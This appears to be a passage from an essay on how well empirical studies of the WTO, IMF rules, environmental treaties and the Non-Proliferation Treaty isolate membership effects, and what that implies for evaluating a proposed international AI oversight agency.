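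Chemutai and Escaith tried to reduce selection bias by grouping WTO entrants with similar developing countries that were already GATT members. In a simple model, joining had no statistically significant effect on trade. In a fuller model, it raised trade by between 2 and 6 percent of national income, depending on how they accounted for the similarity of trade from one year to the next. The effect of joining was clearer than the effect of the depth of the commitments. The groups were based on data from 1995 to 2000, and some entrants, such as Bulgaria and Latvia, had joined by 2000, so accession may have influenced the characteristics used to match them. Chemutai and Escaith called their work exploratory and urged caution.

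Researchers also have to decide who counts as a member. Chemutai and Escaith report that a 2004 study by Rose found no significant effect of GATT/WTO membership on trade. In 2007, Tomz and colleagues replied that many colonies and newly independent states had the rights and duties of members without formally joining, and found a substantial effect after reclassifying them. Taiwan could raise the same question for an AI agency if it accepted inspections without becoming a party.

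### Do demanding terms keep states out?

Simmons also examined which governments accepted Article VIII. A ten-point rise in the share of a region's countries that had accepted it was associated with a 31 percent higher rate of acceptance among the others. This pattern held after she controlled for economic conditions, but neighbours may share pressures that she did not measure. Governments borrowing from the IMF were less likely to accept, which suggests that the fund did not use its loans to demand acceptance.

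Davis and Wilf found that political ties mattered more than gains from trade cooperation for GATT and WTO membership. This adds to the problem of selection, because a government that joins to please an ally may also comply to please it. A researcher who leaves out the alliance would then overstate the effect of membership.

In *Is There a "Depth versus Participation" Dilemma in International Cooperation?* (2013), Thomas Bernauer and colleagues used data on more than 200 global environmental treaties to test whether demanding terms reduce membership. Treaties with more specific obligations had fewer members, but treaties with monitoring and enforcement provisions did not. Treaties that offered assistance attracted noticeably more members, as the ten-state example in the club models would predict.

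The result on monitoring is encouraging for an AI agency but could easily mislead. Negotiators may include strict monitoring only when they expect governments to accept it, in which case the data would leave out the treaties that would have driven states away. Environmental monitoring is also usually much less intrusive than an inspection of a frontier laboratory. The study's evidence on assistance is more persuasive, although donors may have offered help to treaties that were already popular.

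### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and few have built nuclear weapons, but most members never tried to build them and might never have done so even without the treaty. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu addressed this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) by estimating how inclined each government already was to accept such commitments and adjusting for this when comparing members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

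Their method deals with selection better than a simple comparison, but a government's general attitude to treaties may not reveal its attitude to nuclear weapons. India could be willing to sign many other agreements and still want nuclear weapons because of China. American protection may also have persuaded some allies both to join the treaty and to forgo nuclear weapons. If so, the treaty's estimated effect would include some of the effect of that protection.

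Perhaps two dozen states have ever seriously pursued nuclear weapons, so reclassifying one or two could noticeably change an estimate. South Africa would count as a success for the treaty in a simple comparison, although it decided to disarm before joining. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all pursued weapons as members. Since almost every state had joined by the late 1990s, comparisons between members and non-members also rely heavily on the Cold War, when the superpowers had unusual influence over their allies.

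### Applying the findings to AI

Studies of an AI agency would have even fewer important cases than studies of the NPT. If the United States and China both joined and both stopped training larger models, no statistical method could separate the agency's effect from a change of mind by the two governments. Adding a hundred countries without frontier laboratories would enlarge the sample, but researchers would learn little from it about how the two powers behave.

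Researchers also have no record of states' AI training comparable to the IMF data that made the dispute over Article VIII possible. The IMF had published information on payment restrictions for decades, including for countries that had not accepted the rule, so von Stein could see behaviour change before the legal commitment. An agency could begin a similar record before its first member joins by estimating chip stocks and large training runs in every country, and could keep estimating them for countries that stay out. Its estimates for those countries would be less accurate because inspectors could not visit them, so researchers might mistake a difference in what the agency could see for a difference in behaviour.

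The rewards would also differ, because investors may avoid a country that suddenly blocks payments but might welcome a secret training run that produced a better model. An AI agency therefore could not count on markets to enforce its rules in the way Simmons described. Economic growth would also be a poor measure of the agency's success, because any advanced chips members received might speed up their growth even if the entry conditions had not changed how they treated dangerous AI.

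The agency could learn more by planning a comparison in advance. Suppose 40 countries with small data centres applied for help setting up a regulator, and the agency could assist only ten a year. If it drew lots for the order, researchers could compare the countries already helped with those still waiting, because chance would have decided which countries were in each group. This would show whether assistance produced working regulators, but not whether a state with frontier laboratories would give up a valuable project.

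For the United States and China, researchers would have to rely on the details of each decision. They could look for chip orders that companies cancelled after their government joined, or training runs that engineers scheduled and then abandoned. A company might also cancel a run because it cost too much, so researchers would need internal documents and interviews to find out why.
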